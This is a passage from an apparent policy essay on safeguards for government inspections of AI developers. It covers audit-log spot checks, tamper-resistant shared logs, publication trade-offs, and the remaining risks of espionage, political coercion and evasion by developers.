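Spot checks of the access logs would be more likely to catch an inspector who browses many files out of curiosity than one who steals a single valuable file. Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of the files that inspectors open, and always recognise when someone had no good reason to open one. An inspector who opened 40 files out of curiosity would have an 87% chance of being caught, but one who opened a single valuable file would have only a 5% chance. Reviewers should therefore check every request for the most sensitive files, such as those describing training methods. The developer and the regulator should each keep a copy of the log so that neither can change it unnoticed.

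Some safeguards conflict with others. Strict purpose limits could stop inspectors from following up something odd. Nuclear inspectors might have found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor that way. The law could let inspectors ask a judge to widen the inspection the same day. Public reports can reveal security weaknesses, so the regulator may have to delay some details until the developer has fixed the problem. It should still publish how many inspections it made at each company, why it made them and how often it asked for more access. This information would reveal few secrets and would make it easier to notice if one company was treated unusually.

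Together, the seven safeguards would make bulk theft from the regulator and casual snooping much less likely. They would be less effective against a trained spy among the inspectors, who could memorise an important idea without copying anything. They also would not fix the shortage of independent experts, so inspectors would often be examining former colleagues or possible future employers.

Political coercion would remain the most serious risk of abuse. An inspection law can limit what officials do with inspections, but a government that wanted to punish a developer could still cancel its contracts or restrict its exports, as the Trump administration did to Anthropic. Other laws, and courts that acted quickly, would have to limit those powers.

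The safeguards also do almost nothing to prevent evasion, and a few make it easier by giving developers more time and opportunity to hide things. Surprise visits with a warrant and orders to preserve records would partly offset this at declared sites. To detect undeclared work, especially abroad, inspectors would still depend on chip records, intelligence and people willing to talk.
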